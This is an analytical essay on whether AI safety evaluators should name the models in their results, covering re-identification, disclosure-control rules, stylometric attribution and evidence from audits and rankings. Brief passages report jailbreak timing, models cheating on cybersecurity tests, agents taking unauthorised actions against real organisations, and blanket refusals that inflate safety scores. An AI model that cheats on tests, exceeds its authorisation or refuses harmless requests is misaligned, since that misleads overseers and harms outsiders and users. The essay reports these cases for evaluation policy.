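UK AISI plotted each model at its first release date, although it had tested later versions of some older models. This can make abilities appear months earlier than they arrived, and so make progress look slower than it was. If the points were named, outsiders could check which versions were affected.

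A line showing the best score so far would be a poor way to report on safeguards. It suits dangerous abilities better, because the highest score describes the greatest threat. The best-protected model's score is little guide to the danger, since someone who wants harmful help can go to the worst-protected model. The institute found that progress on safeguards could look fast or slow depending on which systems and types of request it measured.

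### The 40-fold difference

The report's main example on safeguards compares two unnamed systems released six months apart, rather than showing a trend line. Both had protections against helping with biological weapons and similar misuse. The institute's experts took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for Model A and more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, to find one for Model B.

This shows that at least one developer had made its safeguards much harder to defeat, so weak safeguards were not the best that anyone could do. Experts still defeated the stronger system with less than a working day of effort. The institute also reports that experts needed very different amounts of time to defeat two recent models' safeguards for the same type of request, so buyers cannot assume that leading products offer similar protection.

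The comparison is weaker evidence that safeguards are improving over time, though the government used it that way. The Trends Report's summary calls the result a "difference", the institute's shorter post calls it an "increase", and the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls it a "40-fold improvement" between "model generations".

The word "improvement" would be fair if Models A and B came from the same company. If they came from different companies, the gap might only mean that the second company had worked harder on its safeguards. UK AISI attributes most differences in protection between systems to the effort companies put in and their decisions about where to use their strongest defences. It could have resolved the doubt by stating whether the two models had the same developer, without naming any company.

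The comparison is based on one test of each system, in one of the most heavily defended areas. The tests measured whether the models complied with harmful requests, not whether their answers were accurate or usable by a novice.

A university choosing an AI system for its biology laboratories cannot find out from the report:

- which product took 10 minutes to defeat and which took 7 hours
- whether the weaker one is still on sale
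- whether its developer has fixed the problem
- how well either system is protected against other kinds of misuse

A regulator outside the UK government would have the same difficulty, since it could not tell which company to question or compare the result with what that company tells its customers. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* gives businesses the sound advice that safety is not guaranteed even when they buy from the most trusted suppliers, but this does not help them choose a supplier.

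Letters can also mislead readers when a report reuses them. The Trends Report refers to Models A, B and C in both its safeguards comparison and its political persuasion results, and readers should not assume that the letters stand for the same systems in both.

### Findings about the method

An evaluator can also emphasize what it learned about testing over what it learned about models. The network did this in its 2025 agent exercise. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the participants focused on problems of method "rather than examining test results and model capabilities" because agent testing was so new. Earlier exercises had shown that small changes in method could greatly affect the results.

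The institute gives no separate reason for hiding the models' names, but the same argument supports doing so. If scores depend heavily on the setup, a ranking that names the models would make readers more confident than the evidence justifies. Seah and colleagues ran each model only once on the 156 tasks in each language, so a 2-point gap was a difference of about three tasks.

UK AISI led the other half of the exercise, on cybersecurity, which used two open models called E and F. Several findings from the two halves are useful to other evaluators whatever the models were:

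- Doubling the limit on how much text an agent could process, from 2.5 million tokens to 5 million, produced almost no extra successes.
- Models E and F met faults in the test machines on 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed, so their scores may have been too low.
- Two AI judges disagreed with human markers about 23 and 28 percent of the time. They were usually more lenient, although both were stricter on the tasks in Mandarin.

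Other findings lose much of their value without names. Model F became less accurate as the temperature setting rose, while Model E hardly changed. Another evaluator cannot tell which pattern to expect from its own model and has to run a trial, as UK AISI recommends. Someone choosing an AI judge would also like to know which of the two judges, Models C and D, disagreed less with people. The judges were not the agents under test, so the network could have named them and kept the agents anonymous. The judges' developers might still have objected, since a poor record as a judge can also embarrass a company.

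The network also published pass rates for the labelled agents, so the exercise did not avoid scores altogether. A report that described only methods would protect developers more than any other format, but it would put no pressure on them to fix anything.

### The UK institute's named results

UK AISI does not always withhold names. *Updates on AISI's work*, an index of its posts, shows that it was naming models in 2024, a year before the Trends Report.

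| Date | Subject | How the institute identified the models |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Dangerous abilities and safeguards | Five colours |
| November 2024 | Test before release, with the US institute | Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| December 2024 | Test before release, with the US institute | OpenAI's o1 |
| July 2025 | International exercise on agents | Models A to F |
| November 2025 | Tests for misaligned behaviour | Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and an early Opus 4.5 |
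| December 2025 | Trends across more than 30 systems | No names |
| Spring 2026 | Cybersecurity ability | Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, in separate posts |
| July 2026 | Gap between open and closed models in cybersecurity | Open models included GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro |
| September 2026 | Unauthorised attacks in simulations | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra |

Reports about a single commercial model tend to name it, while surveys of many models have tended not to. Cybersecurity results have appeared in both forms, so the subject alone does not explain the difference. The institute has named models in both favourable and unfavourable results. It described GPT-5.5 as one of the strongest models it had tested on cybersecurity tasks, and it reported that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. The summary of the GPT-6 Astra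 results compares it only with models from the same company, so customers can learn that it did worse without seeing OpenAI ranked against its rivals.

The institute has studied the gap between open and closed models in both ways. The Trends Report used other organisations' data to put the gap at four to eight months. The July 2026 study used the institute's own cybersecurity tests and found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Policymakers can use either to estimate how soon a dangerous ability might become freely available, but a security team needs the second to know which downloadable models to prepare for.

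Some of the 2026 reports name models from competing companies together. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes models breaking the rules of cybersecurity tests. CyberScoop lists the tested models as OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 5.5 and 5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, all of which tried to cheat. Since the finding applied to every model, naming them did not single out either company.

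The institute's report on an incident that summer treated developers less evenly. During a cybersecurity test, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. UK AISI catalogued 19 such actions and attributed 17 to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, which was running with some safeguards switched off. It had run the test 122 times across several models. These figures are counts of actions, not rates, so a reader would need to know how many runs each model had to compare the two. Naming the developers was still easier to justify here than in a trend report, because the actions had affected outsiders.

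#### The search for a policy

In its public statements on disclosure, UK AISI does not say when it will name a model. In *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), it committed to publishing "a select portion" of its results, subject to limits on proprietary, sensitive and national security information. It kept the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could use them to manipulate a test. In November 2024, it repeated that it could not release everything because results often contain sensitive material.

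Ministers have come closest to stating a rule. In January 2026, a parliamentary question noted that Google DeepMind had given the institute early access to Gemini 3 and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on which models it is testing or can access, "due to commercial and security sensitivities". The institute aims to publish results where those sensitivities allow. Narayan (2026), in *Grok*, gave a similar answer in February when asked whether the institute had assessed xAI's chatbot before its launch, and did so again in March.

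These answers cover which models the institute tests, but not why it publishes one result under a company's name and another under a letter. They also make it hard to interpret a model's absence from the named reports. The institute may not have tested Grok before launch, or it may have tested the model and found little wrong or a great deal.

A written rule on when to use names would help both readers and developers. The institute could, for example, commit to naming the model in any report about a single publicly available model, and to using labels instead of names in surveys of several companies. If it adopted the rule before testing began, a company with a poor result would find it harder to argue that the institute had named it for political reasons.

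## Checking whether an unnamed result can be traced

An evaluator that leaves names out of a report has to check that readers can't work them out from what remains. Statisticians call this re-identification, and it is hard to prevent in AI because few developers build the strongest models. If each yes/no clue halves the list of candidates, a reader needs about 20 clues to pick one patient out of a million hospital records, but only three to pick one developer out of eight. Those three could be that the model has closed weights, came out in the spring and cannot process video.

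Some readers also have more information than others. A newspaper has only what is public, but a developer whose model was evaluated usually knows its own scores and can remove them from the published figures to learn about its rivals.

### Subtracting the known scores

Suppose a report says that four developers averaged 61 out of 100 on a safety test, and three of them have published their own scores of 70, 66 and 58. The four scores must add up to 4 × 61, or 244. The three published scores add up to 194, so the fourth developer scored 50.

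Rounding the average gives only limited protection. If the evaluator had rounded it to the nearest whole number, a reader could still place the fourth score between 48 and 52, because the rounding error is multiplied by four when the average is converted to a total. Rounding to the nearest 5 would give an average of 60 and widen the range to between 36 and 56, but the reader could still tell that this developer came last.

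Readers can combine two averages to work out a score that neither reveals alone. Suppose an evaluator reports in March that four models averaged 61, and in June that the same four and a fifth model averaged 64. If the first four scores haven't changed, the fifth model scored (5 × 64) − (4 × 61), or 76. A single report has the same problem if it gives one average for all the models and another for the open ones, and only one model is closed.

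### Tests from official statistics

Statistical offices have long had to publish figures on industries with few firms, and they apply three main tests before releasing a total.

The simplest check is a minimum group size, often three firms. With only two, each could subtract its own figure from the total and get the other's exactly. An AI evaluator should count developers rather than models, since five models from one company count as only one developer. A best-so-far trend line fails this check at every step, because each step is a single model's score.

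The dominance rule forbids publishing a total if the largest firm, or the largest few, account for more than a set share of it. An office might set the limit at 75 percent for one firm or 85 percent for two.

The p% rule asks how closely one firm could estimate another's figure. The greatest danger comes from the second-largest firm estimating the largest, so the office may publish only if

T − x₁ − x₂ ≥ (p/100) × x₁

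where T is the total and x₁ and x₂ are the two largest figures. Suppose an evaluator counts 100 safety incidents, of which one developer has 70, a second has 25 and the rest have 5 between them. The second developer subtracts its own 25 and learns that the first had at most 75. That is within about 7 percent of the truth, so a 10 percent rule forbids publication. To pass, the smaller developers would need at least 7 incidents between them. The one-firm dominance rule would have let this total through, since 70 percent is under its limit, but the two-firm rule would have blocked it at 95 percent.

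Even the p% rule assumes that the second developer knows nothing about the smaller ones. If the smaller developers have published their 5 incidents, the second developer can work out the 70 exactly.

Both rules suit counts and amounts of money, where a large figure makes up most of the total. For averages of test scores, an evaluator can work out what each developer could learn about the others from its own score. If three developers average 60 and one of them scored 20, it knows the other two total 160. No score can exceed 100, so each of the others must have scored at least 60. If it had scored 90 instead, it would learn only that the other two total 90.

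### Why differential privacy fails for four developers

Differential privacy replaces these case-by-case tests with a mathematical guarantee. The publisher adds random noise to a statistic so that changing one participant's data alters the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e<sup>ε</sup>. At ε = 1, this factor is about 2.7, and a smaller ε gives more privacy.

The usual method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails. The scale of the noise is the most that one participant could change the statistic, divided by ε. If one developer's score went from 0 to 100, the mean of four scores would change by 25 points, so at ε = 1 the noise has a scale of 25 points. The published mean would be wrong by 25 points on average, and by more than 50 about 14 percent of the time. A true mean of 61 could easily be published as 36 or 86.

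With 4,000 participants, noise with a scale of only 0.025 points would give the same guarantee. Similarly, the noise in the reusable holdout is tolerable because it has to hide single items among thousands.

Setting ε to 10 would cut the noise scale for four developers to 2.5 points, but the factor would then be about 22,000, which is hardly a guarantee. The evaluator could instead announce that it will count any score below 40 as 40 and any above 80 as 80. One developer could then move the mean by at most 10 points, but noise on that scale would still hide most real differences between leading models. Each additional statistic also weakens the protection. Five averages, each released at ε = 1, allow a combined factor of e<sup>5</sup>, or about 148.

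### Dates and matching scores

UK AISI's Trends Report plots unnamed models at their public release dates. If a trend line rises in a week when only one leading developer released a model, readers can tell whose model it was. A line showing the best score so far narrows the candidates further, because it rises only when a model sets a record.

The gap between two releases is also a clue. The report's two systems with a 40-fold difference in safeguards came out six months apart. Eight models released at three-month intervals would form 28 pairs, but only 6 would be six months apart. Just before the comparison, UK AISI gives OpenAI's and Anthropic's methods as examples of the safeguards behind recent progress. It doesn't say that either system came from those companies, but a reader trying to name the systems would probably start with them.

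Another chart compares models' resistance to attack with their scores on GPQA. Developers and outside testers publish GPQA scores for named models, so a reader could try to identify a model on the chart by matching its score to a published one. Scores can vary by several points between setups, so more than one model would match in a crowded part of the chart.

An evaluator's later reports can also reveal which models produced the unnamed results in its earlier ones. The Trends Report's cybersecurity chart shows progress at four levels of difficulty without naming models. Four months later, UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* charted named models on the two easier levels, going back to November 2022. The institute doesn't say whether the two charts use identical tasks, but both average 10 runs for the older models, and a reader could lay one over the other.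 In May 2026, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* named models on its measure of task length, which the Trends Report had shown only as a trend without model names. Naming them probably did little harm, because the institute had by then chosen to name models in this area, but an evaluator that had promised lasting anonymity would have broken its promise.

Matching an unnamed result to a model can also go wrong because a model may have several versions with different scores. The first version of Mythos Preview that UK AISI tested completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version did so in 6 of 10.

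### Labels, descriptions and public tasks

If a report uses the same label for a model in every table, a reader who identifies the model in one table can identify it in all of them. Suppose Model C scores 71.4 percent on a public coding benchmark and complies with 38 percent of harmful requests on a private test. If only one company has advertised a coding score of 71.4 percent, a reader can link the 38 percent to that company, even though nobody outside the evaluator has seen the private test.

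A description works like a name if only one model fits it. "Larger, closed weights" covers several models, but adding that the model accepts video and can read a million tokens at once might leave only one.

Singapore AISI published the tasks and software from its data-leakage tests with South Korea, so a reader could run them on every large closed model and see which came closest to Model A's score of 57 percent fully safe runs. The standard error over 109 runs is under 5 points, so a model that scored 36 percent would almost certainly not be Model A. The reader could also compare other figures, such as how many runs exceeded the step limit. The comparison would require Singapore's software, because South Korea's gave Model A only 35 percent. Publishing the test makes the results easier to verify, but also easier to trace.

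### Two mystery models

Companies sometimes release a model without a name to see how people react, and users try to guess who made it. Two cases from 2026 had opposite outcomes.

On 11 March, a free model named Hunter Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. DZRH's *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing* describes tests by Reuters in which the chatbot called itself a Chinese model and said its training data ended in May 2025. Both details also fitted DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose own chatbot gave the same month, and many people suspected that Hunter Alpha was DeepSeek's next model. A week later, the phone and car maker Xiaomi revealed that the model was its own, according to The Standard's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4*.

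Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter on 20 August, and this time the main guess about its developer was right. *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha* lists the clues that pointed to Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. The company had repeatedly tested models under "Alpha" codenames, and Ox Alpha's answers were nearly identical to those of its known models. The tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, also matched. Tokenizers differ between developers, so the token count for a given text can help identify who made a model. An evaluator who prints an exact token count beside a transcript may give readers the same clue. SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai open-sources ‘Ox Alpha’ model as GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026) reports that Z.ai released the model under that name on 26 August.

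Anyone could query these models directly, which readers of a report with pseudonyms cannot do. But the Hunter Alpha case shows that a wrong guess can hurt a company that had nothing to do with the result, and such reports carry the same risk. The error can also persist. *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha* still treats Hunter Alpha as the debut of DeepSeek's V4, five months after Xiaomi claimed the model. Denying one wrong guess leaves fewer developers to suspect, so an evaluator should refuse to confirm or deny any guess, and say so in advance.

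### Recognising a model from its writing

Sometimes a model's output includes its name. Singh and colleagues asked unnamed models on Chatbot Arena to identify themselves, and traced 64 private models to 10 developers from the answers. They could not identify another 14. An evaluator can easily search its transcripts for the names of models and companies, but removing a model's style is much harder.

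In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek and trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each. On new answers, it identified the right model 97.1 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Much of this accuracy came from word choice. A classifier trained on answers with their words in random order still got 88.9 percent right. ChatGPT often used "certainly" and "overall", while Claude often used "according to" and "based on". Telling apart four sizes of the same Qwen model was harder, with 59.8 percent accuracy compared with 25 percent for guessing. Style therefore reveals the developer more readily than the exact model, which makes it harder for an evaluator to hide the developer.

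Newer models are no harder to recognise. Žatuchin (2026), in *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations*, studied answers about products and companies from GPT-5.2, Grok, Perplexity and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one of them with web search. The first 800 characters of an answer identified its source 97.84 percent of the time. Just 24 measures of formatting identified it 95.79 percent of the time, so hiding the brand names made almost no difference.

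*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) describes a simpler method that doesn't need thousands of samples, and tests it on 22 models from Chatbot Arena. For each prompt, the researchers collected 50 answers from the target model and 50 from others, then trained a classifier on word counts alone. With well-chosen prompts, it recognised most models over 95 percent of the time. Maths questions and prompts in languages other than English were among the most revealing. If an evaluator prints a prompt beside an unnamed model's answer, readers can try this method by putting the same prompt to every candidate.

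The paper also shows how recognising a model can help people target its developer. In a simulation based on past votes, an attacker who could recognise the top-ranked model needed 748 hostile votes to push it down to third. Chatbot Arena's operators said they knew of no such attack on the real leaderboard.

These methods cannot always identify the right model. *Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?* (2024) makes the theoretical point that two models can produce the same text with different probabilities, so a single passage never proves which one wrote it. Classifiers also do badly with models they were not trained on. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the training data, their classifier attributed 82.8 percent of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. A reader with excerpts from an unreleased model could therefore confidently name the wrong company. A different setup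 can also hide a model. In Žatuchin's study, a classifier trained without answers from a web-search setup recognised none of the 120 answers Grok gave in that setup.

Systems were much harder to identify from summary figures than from text. Žatuchin also trained a classifier on group statistics, such as how many brands a system mentioned per answer. After training on questions about which companies lead a market, it assigned all 22 groups of gift recommendations to the wrong system. An unnamed model's average is hard to recognise unless somebody has published a comparable one, but a single paragraph of its writing may be enough to identify it.

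### Remedies and their costs

An evaluator can shuffle the labels for each table, so that Model A in one is Model C in another. A reader who has identified a model in the first table then has to guess its row in the second, with a one in four chance of guessing correctly if there are four models. The reader has a better chance if the same model is obviously the strongest in both tables. Shuffling also stops readers from following one model across tests, as they could with UK AISI's colours.

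**Coarser dates** can make an unnamed result harder to trace. If three leading developers each release a model in the same quarter, plotting by quarter leaves three candidates where an exact date would leave one. But coarser dates also blur the pace of progress. With half-year dates, two models in neighbouring periods could have come out a day apart or nearly a year apart. That would make it harder to spot changes like the fall in UK AISI's estimated doubling time for cybersecurity tasks from 8 months to 4.7.

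Merging two groups of four developers into one of eight makes each score harder to recover, but it also hides bad results. If seven models score 80 and one scores 40, the average is 75, which gives readers no reason to suspect that one model did much worse.

**Suppressed cells.** The evaluator can leave out a figure that fails the p% rule, but usually has to leave out a second one as well. Suppose a table divides 100 incidents into 60 from chatbots, 35 from coding agents and a blank for medical tools. Readers can subtract to find that the blank is 5. If the evaluator also leaves out the 35, readers can work out only that the two missing figures add up to 40, but the table loses a figure that was safe to publish by itself.

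**Paraphrased transcripts.** Having another model paraphrase a transcript does little to hide which model wrote it. Sun and colleagues' classifiers identified the source of 91.4 percent of paraphrased answers and 91.8 percent of those translated into Chinese, after training on text rewritten in the same way. One-paragraph summaries reduced this to 58.1 percent. But if an evaluator publishes ten summaries under one label, a reader can classify each one and choose the model named most often. That choice would be right more than nine times in ten if the errors are independent and spread evenly over the other four models. Summaries also prevent readers from judging the model's exact words, which are often the reason for publishing a transcript. Describing the behaviour in the evaluator's own words and saying how often it occurred, without quoting anything, is usually safer.

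### A tracing test before publication

People who know which model is which are poor judges of whether readers could work it out. Before publishing, an evaluator should ask someone outside the team to try to name the models.

1. **Choose the tester.** This should be somebody who follows the industry closely but doesn't know which models took part. The tester signs a confidentiality agreement.
2. **Hand over everything readers will get.** That includes charts, data files and any hidden information in them, such as a model's name in a file's properties. The tester also needs the evaluator's earlier reports, a web browser and a budget for questioning public models.
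3. **Ask for a name, a probability and a reason for every label.** Two days is probably enough for a short report. If the draft quotes any model, the tester should put the same prompts to the likely candidates and compare the answers.
4. **Repeat the test from each developer's position.** The evaluator tells a tester which row belongs to one developer, and asks what that developer could now work out about the rest. This needs a different tester for each developer, because nobody can forget a name.
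5. **Compare the guesses with luck.** Somebody who matches four names to four labels at random will get one right on average, and two or more right 29 percent of the time. The reasons therefore matter more than the tally. "Only one company released a model that week" is a serious leak even if every other guess was wrong.
6. **Fix the leak and test again with a new person.** If a fix would remove the finding that made the report worth publishing, the evaluator has to choose between naming the developer, with its knowledge, and leaving the result out.
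7. **Keep the answer key and the list of clues.** Before each later report, somebody should check whether its named scores, dates or transcripts would expose a model in an earlier one.

An AI model can make a quick first attempt at step 3. The evaluator should use an open model on its own machine, because sending the draft to a commercial chatbot could put unpublished results on the servers of a company that appears in them.

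## What happens when results carry a developer's name

Keeping developers anonymous takes work, and it may remove a reason for them to improve. Few researchers have measured what companies do after an evaluator publishes their names. The best-known study is of software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph.

### The face analysis audit

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's audit Gender Shades tested gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese company that makes Face++. The test photographs showed members of parliament, with roughly equal numbers of men and women and of lighter- and darker-skinned people. All three classifiers made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women.

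Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* and added products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap between best- and worst-served groups, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2 percent | 0.5 percent | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
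| Megvii | Yes | 9.9 percent | 1.6 percent | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1 percent | 4.4 percent | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6 percent | Not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7 percent | Not tested | 31.4 points |

All three companies named in the audit had released new versions, and their error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. In 2018, Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named, had error rates similar to those of the named companies before the audit.

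The audit probably contributed to the improvements. IBM and Microsoft both referred to it when they announced their new versions, and the improvements were largest for the group on which it had found the worst errors. That group also had the most room for improvement, since the products already made almost no mistakes on lighter-skinned men.

The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence. Nobody had tested their products in 2017, so they may have been improving just as fast from a worse start. They also weren't a random sample, because Raji and Buolamwini picked Amazon for its use by police and Kairos for its public response to the first audit. And with only five companies, three picked at random would have been the three most accurate 1 time in 10.

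The first audit tested three companies, warned them privately and then named them in public, while Amazon and Kairos experienced none of this. The study therefore can't separate the effect of naming companies from the effect of testing them, which is the main difficulty for an evaluator deciding whether to print names.

The dates suggest that the private warning mattered. Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies their paper, with the company names removed, on 19 December 2017, and The New York Times reported the named results on 9 February 2018. IBM released its new version 66 days after the warning and two weeks after the article, so it had probably done much of the work before the article appeared. Microsoft took 189 days and Megvii 190. IBM might have moved just as fast if it had expected no publicity, but the study includes no company that expected none.

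Raji and Buolamwini think naming several companies together helped, because each knew its competitors had seen the results. They argue that anonymous audits put too little public pressure on anyone, and that an audit of one company creates no competition.

The improvements may also have been narrower than they look. Nobody had given the companies the test photographs, but the first paper contained enough information to rebuild the set, and Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge that the products may have become overfitted to it. IBM announced an error rate of 3.5 percent on darker-skinned women in its own version of the test, counting only the answers its software gave with at least 99 percent confidence. The follow-up audit found 17 percent. In 2019, NIST tested 189 algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were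 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones.

An evaluator could run a better experiment by testing six developers, sending each a private report, publicly naming three at random, and retesting all six on new items. Even then, there would be a 1 in 20 chance that the three named developers all improved more than the other three by luck alone. There may never be enough leading AI developers to measure the effect of naming precisely.

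### Two rankings of AI companies

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores named companies on 100 kinds of information they could disclose, such as where their training data came from or how much energy training used. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports average scores of 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025.

Every company scored in both 2023 and 2024 published new information, covering 16.6 of the 100 indicators on average. Naming the companies may have prompted this, but the researchers had also changed their method. In 2023 they searched for public information themselves, and in 2024 they asked companies to send in reports. Some companies might have disclosed more in 2023 if they had been asked.

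The fall in 2025 is just as hard to interpret. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers replaced many indicators and made others stricter, so the two averages don't measure quite the same thing. But these changes can't explain why Mistral lost 37 points and Meta 29 while Amazon, scored on the same indicators, lost only 2. Some companies also withdrew information. AI21 Labs, which still finished among the top three, no longer disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions it had reported the year before.

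Publishing scores did not make low-scoring companies improve steadily or keep high-scoring ones open. Among the six companies scored in all three years, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second place in 2023 to the bottom two places in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history. The top three companies all sell mainly to businesses, which may be more likely to ask for the information the index covers. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of large developers, all finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one.

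The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025. This drop is weak evidence that low public scores drive companies away, because seven of the nine companies scored in both years submitted reports again. The other two, Anthropic and Mistral, did not, and the researchers scored them anyway from public information.

The second ranking, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), grades nine companies on their safety practices. Seven outside experts give each company letter grades based on evidence about 37 indicators, and the institute averages their grades. The institute, a US nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, says it wants to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

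| Company | Grade, winter 2025 | Grade, summer 2026 | Score out of 4.3, summer 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | No |
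| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | No |

The best evidence that the pressure works is Meta's rise from sixth place to fourth after it published a more detailed safety framework. But the Future of Life Institute notes that deadlines under EU and US laws were approaching, which gave Meta another reason to publish one. In the same report, the institute criticises Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for weakening or dropping promises to pause development if their models came close to certain danger levels. The ranking had not prevented this, but it drew attention to it, and Axios made it the main story of *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

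The five companies that answered the institute's survey took the top five places. Answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators, and the answers gave the experts more to credit, so the ranking doesn't show that these companies are safer. The institute says it often can't tell a company with poor practices from one that discloses little.

xAI had answered every survey since the first edition but did not answer this one. Fortune (2025) reported that five of eight companies had replied in the winter, so at least one other company must have started answering as xAI stopped. Mistral, graded for the first time, told AFP that the framework doesn't suit the way it develops models, which anyone can download and modify. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that his staff had contacted Mistral "many, many times".

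Named rankings can also do harm by accident. OpenAI fell from C+ to C, missing the boundary by 0.02 points, and one sentence in the institute's own report still gives it a C+. *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, a news agency story published by NDTV, put DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth in one passage, but the index had Z.ai fifth and DeepSeek eighth. Z.ai had answered the survey and passed, yet some readers will have wrongly concluded that it came next to last.

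### Hospital report cards

Health researchers have studied named results for much longer. New York State began publishing hospitals' death rates for heart bypass patients in December 1990, and added rates for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons can see signs of illness that a database doesn't record.

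A hospital could lower its published death rate by turning away very sick patients, even if more people died as a result. A hypothetical hospital operates on 80 fairly healthy patients, of whom 1 percent die, and 20 very sick ones, of whom 10 percent die. On average, 2.8 of its 100 patients die. The hospital then turns away 10 of the very sick patients, and its published death rate falls to 2 percent. If 20 percent of the patients it turned away die without the operation, the expected number of deaths among the original 100 rises from 2.8 to 3.8. Adjusting for illness would remove the hospital's advantage only if the state could measure how sick each patient was.

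Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, give two further reasons why surgeons might avoid sick patients. Weak surgeons may do almost as well as good ones on easy cases, so taking easy cases helps them hide the difference. And a surgeon who does few operations a year can end up at the bottom of the list after two or three unlucky deaths.

Dranove and colleagues tested whether this happened by comparing changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states, using records of elderly Americans from 1987 to 1994. Studying only people who had the operation would have missed those whom surgeons turned away, so they also followed everyone admitted with a heart attack, since hospitals have little choice about admitting them.

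The report cards had one clear benefit. More of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, which, as NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients* points out, may be better equipped to treat them. But surgeons shifted bypass operations towards healthier patients, and some severely ill patients received less effective treatments that did not appear on the report cards. Costs rose and patients did worse overall, especially the sicker ones, so Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run. They cite a survey in which 63 percent of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

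The evidence on deaths is less certain. *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*, a review of many such studies, describes the study's estimated 0.45 percentage point rise in the death rate as only marginally significant. Other researchers found that bypass patients in New York did much better after publication, though they looked only at people who had the operation. Kelham, Wragg and Jones (2019), in *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes*, say that reviews of the field mostly find that patients benefit, but that individual studies differ widely. Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026), in *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, find modest improvements in some outcomes and continued avoidance of risky cases.

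Most AI developers can't turn away difficult test questions, because the evaluator chooses them, but they can avoid difficult cases in other ways. A developer could decline to submit its weakest model, or make its chatbot refuse every question about medicines. If the evaluator counts each refusal as a safe answer, the score published under the developer's name improves, but a user who needs to know whether two tablets are dangerous together gets no help. An evaluator can expose these blanket refusals by including harmless medical questions and reporting how often each chatbot refuses them.

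The hospital evidence applies most directly to incident counts. A developer that looks hard for misbehaviour in its own models will find more of it, much as a hospital that accepts the sickest patients will record more deaths. Ranking companies by the number of incidents they disclose would give them a reason to stop looking.

### Bank stress tests

A theoretical argument for restraint comes from bank stress tests, in which a regulator estimates how a bank would cope with a severe recession. Itay Goldstein and Yaron Leitner's *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure* (2018) examines how much of the result the regulator should publish.

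Suppose four banks hold assets worth 130, 110, 90 and 70, and each must sell its assets for at least 95 to stay in business. If investors can't tell the banks apart, they will pay the average value, 100, and all four survive. In effect, the uncertainty insures each bank against holding low-value assets. If the regulator publishes every value, the banks lose that insurance and the two weaker ones fail.

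Withholding every bank's value doesn't always help. If each bank needed 105 instead, none would survive at the average price of 100. Publishing every value would save the two strongest. But if the regulator identified only the weakest bank, the other three would average 110 and all survive. Goldstein and Leitner show that such partial disclosure can do better than publishing everything or nothing. If strong banks know their own value, the regulator may need more than two grades, because those banks could refuse to sell at the average price.

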